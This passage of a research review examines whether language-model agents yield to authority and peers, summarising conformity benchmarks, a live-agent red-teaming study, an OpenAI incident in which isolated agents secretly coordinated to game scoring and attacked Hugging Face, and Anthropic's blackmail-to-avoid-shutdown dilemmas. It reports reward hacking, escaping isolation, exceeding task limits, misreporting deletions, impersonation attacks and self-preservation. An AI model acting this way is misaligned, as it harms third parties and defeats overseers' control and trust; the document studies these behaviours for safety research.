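Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, varied the rank of the speakers in a conversation. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had a model play both roles for up to 15 turns. One character made a request that models are supposed to refuse, and GPT-5 judged whether the other complied.

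| Model | Subordinate asks superior | Superior asks subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more when the request came from a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. The exact rates are doubtful, since the paper elsewhere gives 7.3% instead of 11.5% for Qwen2.5 7B under what seems to be the same condition. The direction of the effect is more convincing, and it matches the Lumen-bench results.

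However, the comparison changes both who asks and who answers. When the principal makes the request, the model that answers is also playing a teacher. Orders from a superior may be more persuasive, or models may portray junior characters as more compliant no matter who is asking. Testing a conversation between two teachers would separate these explanations.

Vijjini favours imitation as the explanation and says in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models are "simply copying" real conversations. The study offers some support for this, because preference training made no significant difference to the effect in the two model families where the researchers compared training stages. But a model that copies how teachers talk to principals is doing what the prompt asked, whereas an operator's assistant isn't asked to play such a role. Some requests were also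 trivial, such as one for a dirty joke, which a teacher might reasonably tell a principal.

### Claimed authority in a live deployment

In all these experiments, the model is told who is in charge, but a deployed agent often has to work that out from a name on a message.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to field evidence. It ran six agents on isolated servers for two weeks. The agents had email accounts and long-term memory, and they could run commands. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, the model that never gave the last shock in the Milgram-style study. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents through email and the chat service Discord, and many tried to make the agents misbehave.

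The agents sometimes followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. An attacker could also impersonate an owner, because the identity displayed in a chat does not prove who is typing. At other times the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge emails and rejecting an attempt at manipulation.

These agents failed in almost the opposite way to Milgram's subjects, who knew exactly who the experimenter was and deferred to him too much. The agents deferred to people who had no authority over them. Kimi's firmness at the shock generator is therefore little evidence of whether it can tell an owner from a stranger. A model could refuse every harmful order and still hand over private emails to a stranger, because reading out an email is harmless when the owner asks.

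Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and a single success was enough to demonstrate one. They don't report how often the agents obeyed strangers, and most of the people involved were experts trying to cause trouble. The study shows that agents can defer improperly outside a scripted test, but not how often ordinary users or operators would encounter this.

No one appears to have published how often deployed assistants carry out harmful instructions from their operators, or how often false claims of authority succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI have, however, published rates of sycophancy towards users in real conversations. Operators' instructions are usually private, and an operator who gives harmful ones has little reason to publish them.

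These studies omit even the obvious laboratory comparison. Researchers could place the same instruction in the operator's standing instructions, in a user's message, or in an email from someone claiming to be the operator. A well-behaved assistant would follow a legitimate instruction, such as a change to the topics it may discuss, only if it appeared in the operator's standing instructions, and would refuse a seriously harmful one from any source. A model that merely responds to commanding language would treat all three sources in much the same way.

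### Steps, tools and consequences

Tool use is the laboratory feature most likely to carry over to deployment, because deployed agents use tools and because what models said proved a poor guide to what they did. But counting tool calls can also mislead. About a quarter of the substantive calls in Lumen-bench changed nothing when the researchers replayed them, and some of the others reported the wrongdoing. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents also overstated what they had done, reporting that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

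Long interactions matter too, but length alone may not make a model more compliant. In the conversations between unequal ranks, compliance fell slightly as the turns went on. In the Milgram-style study, whether the model could see its own earlier comments mattered more. Runs reached the last shock 36% of the time when the program removed those comments and 25% when it kept them. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 55% and 7%. Agent software often trims the history to save money, so an operator could make a model more obedient by deleting its earlier objections. This finding has a good chance of holding in deployment, though the size of the effect probably varies between models.

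The shock-generator setup is unlikely to carry over to real use, because operators rarely prod an assistant repeatedly. They put their orders in the standing instructions before the conversation starts, so the contrast between Lumen-bench's two sets of instructions is a better guide to their influence. The small effect of a superior's order will probably be in the same direction for models that sometimes act harmfully without one, but its size will depend on the model, the language and the request.

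None of the laboratory studies involved real consequences. The live agents could do real damage, at least to their own systems, and one disabled its email program while trying to protect a secret, but nobody had ordered it to go that far. This research therefore hasn't tested how models weigh an authority's order against harm they have good reason to think is real.

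## Whether laboratory results predict yielding to other agents

Developers increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent reviews another's code, reads its findings or hands it a task. An agent in a group may face several peers that all hold the same view. This situation is much closer to Asch's experiment than an argument with a single user is. Most laboratory tests use scripted peers, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 left a detailed record of what hundreds of live agents did and wrote to one another.

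### Peers with a track record

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark for conformity among agents. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly reasoning problems. Each of 11 models answered alone and then in four arrangements with six scripted peers:

- **Correct Guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
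- **Trust:** the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then all give a wrong answer to the last one.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then all give the right answer to the last one.

Nobody tells the model which of the peers' earlier answers were right, so it has to judge that for itself. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the largest model in each series got a question wrong after answering it correctly alone.

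| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all these figures conformity rates, but the Doubt column measures nearly the opposite. In the Doubt condition, the group was right and models went wrong by disagreeing with it, so a model that always follows the group will do well. Qwen2 7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance but only 27.5% under Doubt.

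In the Doubt arrangement, Llama 3 70B lost 69.9% of its correct answers with a majority of six and 32.6% with a majority of three. This effect of majority size resembles Asch's result, except that here the majority was right. With a majority of three, the other three peers had answered the earlier questions correctly and now gave a wrong answer, so a model that kept track of each peer's record should have adopted their wrong answer. Llama instead kept its own answer more often, which suggests that it was reacting to the group and not to the reliability of its members.

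A longer shared history also increased the peers' influence, though by less. Llama's losses in the Trust arrangement rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. A single dissenter did not always help. When one of the six peers gave the right answer, Qwen2 72B's losses in the Trust arrangement rose from about 30% to 39.9%, perhaps because that peer had been wrong on the earlier questions and its support counted against the answer.

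### Who the peers are

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tests how models respond to peers from their own group or another one. Seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and a sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group. In one version, the groups were Blue and Green. The others used true descriptions, labelling the peers as AI assistants or humans, or as members of the model's own family or GPT models. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers that 12 open models abandoned for the peers' wrong answer. Without group labels, it was 13.3%.

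| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The increase for peers from the model's own family and the decrease for human peers could both be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. People show the same pattern much more strongly. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

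Repetition cannot explain these results, because the wrong answer appeared seven times in every condition. Training to please users does not explain them well either, since it should not make a model agree less with a Green majority than with an unlabelled one. Imitation seems the most likely source, because human text contains many examples of people trusting their own side. Models may also have learned something about other AI systems in particular. According to the same paper, developers describe at length how a model should treat its users and specify which agents' instructions it should follow, but do not say how much weight it should give another agent's answer.

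### One correct peer

One truthful partner greatly reduced errors in Asch's experiment, but the effect of a correct peer on a language model depended on the model's size. The table shows average conformity, in percent, as more of the seven unlabelled peers gave the right answer.

| Model size | None correct | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
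| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The larger models conformed less with each additional correct peer, but the smaller ones barely improved until the wrong answer was nearly outvoted. Much of the larger models' advantage seems to come from ability, because they reliably solved more of the questions.

A correct peer from the other group could even make models more likely to follow a wrong majority. When six AI assistants gave a wrong answer and one human gave the right one, models followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AI assistants. The difference is small, but it is a concern for anyone who relies on a human reviewer to correct a group of agents.

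Asking models to reason before answering halved their conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. On this evidence, a group of large models that reason at length should be fairly resistant to its members' mistakes.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, and they began working together to find other ways to get a passing score. This led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

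The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits and could redact their report.

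About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack grew and had been on it for at least four hours by then, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. These agents were a selected group, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. We therefore can't infer from this figure what share of all the agents OpenAI launched would have joined if they had known about the attack.

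Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that skipped one potentially damaging step but otherwise continued. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some agents also pressured others. Certain experiments could help the group only if an agent risked failing its own task, so recruiter agents looked for volunteers. One volunteer promised to take part, then tried to delay. A recruiter replied that the volunteer's own score was already lost, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The volunteer wrote that its gut feeling was against going ahead but that fairness required it, and it apparently went ahead.

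### Why almost all of them joined

Conformity is an obvious explanation. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites the incident as a case of strong pressure to conform, and one agent's reasoning fits that description well. After noting that the attack was outside its task, it wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents also expected to keep working together, and that expectation made most models conform more in Bito and colleagues' fruit vote.

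But the agents also had a goal in common. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every motive each agent gave. Some of the motives were:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test would be scored | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
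| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

An agent trying to find out how its work will be scored has a reason to join regardless of what the others are doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks."

The timing also fits this explanation. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a method worked. Later, an agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work found no sign that the attack would help it and seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. But evidence of success and the number of participants rose together, so an agent that joined late could have been responding to either. Even responding to the evidence could be informational conformity, if the agent relied on its peers' judgment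 that the attack was useful.

A general inclination to help peers explains other behaviour better than it explains the attack. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some passed on their notes as their own runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the common work to others. An inclination to help also explains why some agents risked their own runs, although many of these already believed they could not pass. One such agent still had a very large budget but saw little to lose by helping the group. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

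### Hundreds of copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model with similar tasks and information will often make the same choice without influencing one another. If each copy had a 90% chance of joining once it learned of the opportunity, about 480 of the 533 would have joined even if no copy influenced another. The same total could arise if only a fifth would have joined alone and most of the others followed them, so the total doesn't show how much the agents influenced one another.

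The record clearly shows copies reaching the same idea separately. One agent founded the main message board without knowing that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes, apparently independently, and a third adopted the idea after seeing another agent's mailbox. It took detailed tracing of messages to distinguish independent choice from copying.

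The two models may have joined the attack at different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If these figures are comparable, roughly 29% of its instances joined, against 62% of the internal model's. The group was the same for both, so a difference this large would suggest that the model itself mattered a good deal. But the 5% is a rounded estimate, and the two models may have been running at different times.

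### Training agents to work together

Shared training could lead agents to act together without conformity. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they acted on one another's requests. Wijk and colleagues did not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, writes that in May OpenAI was training a model to collaborate and to keep trying even when a task seemed impossible.

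An agent trained to collaborate tends to do so with any group it meets. It may accept an assignment from the first peer that offers one, whereas an agent that conforms has to see what the others are doing. The training explanation is a version of the view that models learned to defer in post-training, except that the reward comes from successful teamwork and not from pleasing a person. It also makes some of the agents' behaviour look more like obedience than conformity. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions.

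Other reports also make training a plausible cause, but they don't identify which part of it was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviours involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes persistence as a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes agents exchanging messages long before the attack, so the habit did not begin with this group.

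Researchers could test the explanation by comparing versions of the model from before and after it was trained to collaborate. Outsiders cannot do this because OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and closed it to researchers.

### What the agents' reasoning can show

The written reasoning is the best evidence about motives, but most of the analysis came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

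Models also differ in how often they acknowledge being influenced. When Weng and colleagues asked models about answers they had changed to match or oppose the group, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260. None of the motives recorded for the 100 agents was simply following the others. This is some evidence against conformity, but an agent could have followed the others and written only about its task.

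The record is therefore good evidence that agents wanted information about scoring and helped one another at some disadvantage to themselves, and that recruiters applied pressure. It cannot show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

### What the laboratory anticipated

*LLMs Trust Their Own* defends scripted peers by arguing that a model receives everything as text, so it cannot tell a scripted answer from a live one. This argument is good for a single reply but weaker for interactions over several days, because live peers respond to objections, offer help and remind an agent of its promises. The laboratory peers gave only the letter of their answer, without reasons, and nothing depended on whether the model agreed with them.

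The quizzes also measured a different kind of yielding, in which a model gives up a correct answer. Agents on the board mostly kept their view that the attack was outside their task, but took part anyway. In this respect they were more like Milgram's subjects than Asch's, though no experimenter was giving the orders.

Persuasion experiments came closest to predicting the pressure on volunteers. Meincke and colleagues found that models were much more likely to grant an objectionable request after granting a milder one, and the recruiter similarly appealed to an earlier promise. The preference for AI peers in *LLMs Trust Their Own* also fits the agents' readiness to treat one another as a collective. But that study appeared after the incident, and the board had no human members to compare with the agents.

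The finding that reasoning reduces conformity would have been a poor guide to this incident, since the agents reasoned at length and still joined the attack. The finding that larger models are more independent would also have been a poor guide. Both findings may still be correct. If most agents joined because the attack served their own goal, the incident did not test conformity, and careful reasoning would only have helped them pursue that goal.

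The incident gives little support to BenchForm's finding about shared history. Agents that arrived while the attack was under way joined very quickly, so they did not need several rounds to learn to trust the group. The incident also does not show whether one dissenter could have broken the consensus, because it is unclear whether the agent that refused told the others. A single objection did work on a smaller matter, when one agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to data. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. The agents had developed a custom of respecting vetoes, which scripted peers cannot do.

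None of the quizzes let agents organise themselves, recruit volunteers or divide up work, so their results could not have predicted those parts of the incident. A pressure test might predict the direction of an effect, a ranking of models or a rate. The incident can be used to check only the direction, because it involved too few models to check a ranking and no laboratory rate is comparable with the 90% that joined.

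### Separating the explanations

Researchers could recreate the choice in a sealed simulation, with a harmless stand-in for the attack, and change one condition at a time. The three motives should produce different results.

| Condition | If agents conform | If they pursue their own goal | If they want to help peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent finds the opportunity with no peers present | It stays out | It takes part | It stays out |
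| Most peers decline to take part but would benefit from the result | It stays out | It takes part | It takes part |
| The agent has finished its own task, and its peers are taking part | It joins | It stays out | It joins |

Running each condition with several different models would show how much of the uniformity came from using copies of one model. Training only some copies to collaborate would test the effect of shared training.

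The results would matter to anyone who runs agents in groups. *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends that each agent commit to an answer before it sees the other agents' answers. This should reduce conformity, much as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects made fewer errors after signing their own answers. It would do little about hundreds of copies that have the same preferences, because their independent answers would already agree.

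## What yielding shows about how firmly a model holds its values

Developers often write down the values they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character Anthropic intends for Claude and plays a part in its training, though Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Assistants also describe their values when users ask. A value here is a disposition to favour some actions or outcomes over others, such as telling the truth over pleasing someone, whether or not the model feels anything. If a model describes honesty as one of its values and then falsifies a record because a manager insists, it may never have had that value, but other explanations are possible.

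### Four readings of one lapse

Suppose an assistant keeps a clinic's records. In a chat, it says that nobody should falsify medical records. A manager then tells it to put last month's date on a consent form that a patient signed today, because inspectors are coming in the morning, and the assistant does so.

The assistant may lack the value and have learned only to say the right words. It may have the value but give more weight to another one, such as following the operator's instructions. It may have misjudged the situation, perhaps by assuming the patient really signed last month and a clerk typed the wrong date. Or it may know that changing the date is falsification, judge that it should refuse, and do it anyway. Philosophers call the last case weakness of will, or akrasia.

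| Reading | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| It lacks the value | It falsifies records without any pressure when that makes a task easier, especially in settings unlike those in its training |
| Another value outweighs it | It refuses when the falsification would do more harm or the competing reason is weaker, and makes the same trade-off however the prompt is worded |
| It misjudges the situation | It refuses once it learns the missing fact, even though the manager is just as insistent |
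| It knows better and fails to act | It condemns the same act by another agent in the same circumstances, sees no reason that justifies it, and still does it |

Weakness of will is the hardest of these to establish, because a model that lacks the value could also say the act was wrong. Researchers would need evidence that this judgement affects what the model does as well as what it says, such as the model correcting the date once the manager has gone.

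Existing experiments rarely show how firmly a model holds its values. A model that writes that it is distressed while pressing a shock button may be acting against its better judgement, or it may only be playing a part. The agents that attacked Hugging Face after noting that this was outside their task may have cared about staying within the task but cared more about finding out how OpenAI would score them.

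### Why one level of pressure cannot measure firmness

Before asking why a model yields, researchers need to know how its behaviour changes as pressure increases. A simple formula shows why a single test is not enough. Let *v* be the strength of a value, *p* the amount of pressure against it, and *s* the model's sensitivity to that pressure. Suppose the chance that the model acts on the value is

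P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v* − *s*·*p*))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when *v* equals *s*·*p*, more when the value is stronger than the pressure on it, and less when it is weaker. Two imaginary models then behave as follows.

| Model | No pressure (*p* = 0) | Moderate pressure (*p* = 1) | Strong pressure (*p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: *v* = 2.4, *s* = 2 | 92% | 60% | 17% |
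| B: *v* = 0.6, *s* = 0.2 | 65% | 60% | 55% |

Model A nearly always acts on the value when nobody interferes but rarely does so under strong pressure, while Model B is unreliable at any pressure. A researcher who tested only at moderate pressure would rate them as equally firm. A score of 60% at *p* = 1 implies only that *v* − *s* is about 0.4, which can be true of many very different models.

It isn't clear which of the two models holds its value more firmly. Model A's value is stronger, and A is the better choice when pressure is below 1, but B is better above that. A's score falls to 50% at a pressure of 1.2, and B's at 3.

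Testing at a second level of pressure gives estimates of both *v* and *s*, and testing at a third helps check whether the formula fits. With 100 runs each at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, the standard error of *s* would be about 0.4 for Model A and 0.3 for Model B. These errors are small enough to tell the two models apart, but too large to establish that pressure affects Model B.

The formula resembles Yao and colleagues' comparison of a model's lead with the push from a suggested answer, with *v* as the lead and *s*·*p* as the push. Unlike that lead and push, social pressure has no natural unit. Two managers may not exert twice the pressure of one, so models need to be compared on the same prompts. A model may also have a low *s* for peers and a high one for superiors.

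The formula also assumes that *v* stays the same throughout a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) distinguishes "stationary" traits, which stay constant over an interaction, from "reflective" ones, which mirror the model's earlier behaviour in it. Truthfulness and harmfulness were stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. If the clinic assistant's honesty is reflective, backdating one form makes the assistant more likely to backdate the next, so a test of single requests will overstate how firmly it stays honest over a day's work.

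### Moral verdicts under challenge

Experiments on moral judgement often compare only two levels of pressure, no objection and one objection. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a model sees an image, chooses between two answers and then reads a message disagreeing with its choice. Researchers would have to repeat or strengthen the objection to find out how much pressure makes each model yield.

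Other experiments change how a dilemma is presented, without anyone objecting to the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B while keeping the underlying moral conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts were also less stable in ambiguous cases, where models were less consistent to begin with.

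Some of these flips may be misjudgements of the situation. A model with steady values could reach different verdicts on a broken promise depending on whether the person who broke it or the person let down tells the story, because the two accounts suggest different motives. That explanation works less well when only the grammar changes. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model may be robust to paraphrases and changes of format while its moral stance still depends on whether a proposal is worded positively or negatively.

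A steady verdict isn't necessarily an independent one, either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to argue about moral questions, with rewards the model generated itself. The table compares two measures: the share of verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options were swapped, and moral sycophancy, which here means siding with whoever tells the story, whichever side of the conflict they are on.

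| Version of the model | Verdicts that flipped | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| After training | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| Original, shown four chosen examples | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| Original, shown random examples | 4.3% | 48.8% |

Training more than halved the flips but hardly changed the sycophancy. The four chosen examples reduced both without changing the model's weights, so the original model could already judge more independently than it usually did.

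### The situationist argument about people

Philosophers have argued for decades over similar evidence about people. One view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that an honest or compassionate person behaves that way in a wide range of situations. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) quotes the philosopher Mark Alfano's modern version, in which someone with a virtue responds to the relevant reasons in most contexts, and knowing about the virtue helps others predict what they will do.

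Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments in social psychology to argue that few people, if any, have character of this kind. Milgram's is the most famous. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) describes another, in which seminary students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan passed someone who needed help. Those running late were much less likely to stop. Other experiments suggested that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

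None of these details is a good moral reason to behave differently. If being late largely determines whether a student stops to help, the student's compassion seems to explain little. Harman doubted that character traits exist in the ordinary sense, while Doris accepted narrower ones, such as being honest in one kind of situation. Both views are forms of situationism.

Some of its critics dispute the experiments. Others accept that behaviour varies between occasions but point to stable qualities that emerge over longer periods, as *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022) reports. A third group treats virtue as a skill that takes long practice, so most people's failure in an experiment shows only that virtue is rare. Still others include situations in the definition of a trait, as Mischel and Shoda did with their if-then profiles.

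### Whether the argument carries over to models

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran the situationist experiment on models. They placed short stories before moral choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). They had no bearing on the choice, which the prompt set at a later time than the story. The researchers then measured the probability the model gave to the action that followed a common moral rule.

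Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to follow the rule. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even where the right choice was clear. Much of that drop came from adding any irrelevant story, since pleasant and neutral ones also lowered Llama's score. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

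Nobody in these stories wanted the model to do wrong, so the experiment did not involve social pressure. It is still relevant to yielding, because a model that ignores an injured person after reading about a bad smell has a more general problem than deference. A researcher who wants to attribute a model's lapse to pressure from an authority should also test the model with an irrelevant sentence as long as the authority's message.

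The first reply to situationism, that the experiments are unreliable, applies differently to language models. Researchers can run a model thousands of times on almost identical scenes, so chance is less of a problem than in small studies of people. But it is harder to make a detail irrelevant, because everything in a prompt is text that someone chose to include, whereas a shopper has no reason to treat the smell of cinnamon as a message. Shaw and colleagues found passages in Qwen3 4B's reasoning about whether an earlier bad experience might have put the user in a bad mood. The model seems to have been predicting what the user would do instead of deciding what was right, and a changed prediction doesn't show that its own values changed.

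The reply about longer periods only partly works. A model's average behaviour over thousands of requests may be quite stable, and an operator can use it to predict the average over similar requests. But developers keep giving the same model new tools and new kinds of work, so past requests may not resemble future ones. A good average is also little reassurance where one falsified record could cause serious harm.

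The reply that virtue is rare also applies well to language models. Shaw and colleagues suggest that people who behave well in bad circumstances may be rare in the text models learn from, and that stories often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour. If so, a model that writes what people would probably do will often do the wrong thing. But developers may still be able to train models to behave well, even if such behaviour is rare in human text. Some models in Lumen-bench never carried out a harmful request, so the failures of others do not show that every model will yield.

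Defining traits by situation is also easy to apply to models, but it can leave out what developers wanted. An assistant that is honest with customers but dishonest whenever a manager is watching has a regular profile, even though it lacks the general honesty its developers may have intended. Alfano distinguishes "high-fidelity" virtues, which allow near-certain predictions of someone's behaviour, from "low-fidelity" ones, which allow only weak predictions. A clinic needs high fidelity in how an assistant handles medical records, but it could tolerate one that is only usually tactful.

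Situationists also advise people to avoid situations that make good behaviour difficult. Shaw and colleagues recommend the same for models, suggesting, for example, that fact-gathering be separated from the decision and that the model be given only the core facts. The clinic could give its assistant the two dates and the rule about changing them, without the manager's plea about the inspectors. This might improve the assistant's behaviour without making its values any firmer.

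### Whether training makes values hold in new situations

If a trained value holds in situations unlike the training examples, that is good evidence that the model has learned more than a set of correct replies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave models fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the agent learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair.

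Most of the pressure in these dilemmas comes from the agent's goal and the threat of shutdown, not from a group or an insistent manager. The dilemmas therefore provide little evidence about social pressure in particular, but they test whether the agent keeps to a value when acting on it has a downside.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When a model with tools was placed in a dramatic plot, it seems to have defaulted to acting like AI characters in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its good behaviour depended partly on the Assistant persona.

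They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured the average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same, about 85 million tokens (pieces of text) | About 1% |
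| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, although the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Examples that gave ethical reasons worked much better. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant used no tools, yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and took about one twenty-eighth as much text.

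In a broader automated audit, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on advice did better. The company had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone after training on artificial dilemmas but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A low rate of misbehaviour on a pressure test may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model on similar tests.

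Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice, then gave it the relevant part of the constitution and had it rewrite what it had written. Training on the original advice reduced the model's misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%, while training on the rewritten advice nearly eliminated it. This bears on the four readings because, with the text to guide it, the model could evidently recognise good conduct in these situations, even though it did not reliably behave that way.

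But the model's reasoning does not always fit weakness of will. In one transcript from before the training, a model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then put its main goal first. That looks like a misjudgement, or like one value outweighing another. A model trained on the advice considered five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. Written reasoning can be a rationalisation, but here it changed along with the behaviour.

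Anthropic also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment by training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In further tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models still did not fully identify with the Claude character, since they gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought.

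OpenAI had less success with a similar method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between pretraining and post-training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests with chats and agents, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results do not directly conflict, but they suggest that the success of document training depends heavily on how a developer does it.

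In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier paper, which found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly and a less obvious kind did well, but it is a reason not to assume that the better methods have solved the problem. The team had by then investigated several incidents in which Claude and other systems took unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and fictional dilemmas may not capture what went wrong in those incidents.

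Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That will make it harder to establish that a model yielded against its own judgement, because the judgement may never appear in its text.

### What models say they value and what they recommend

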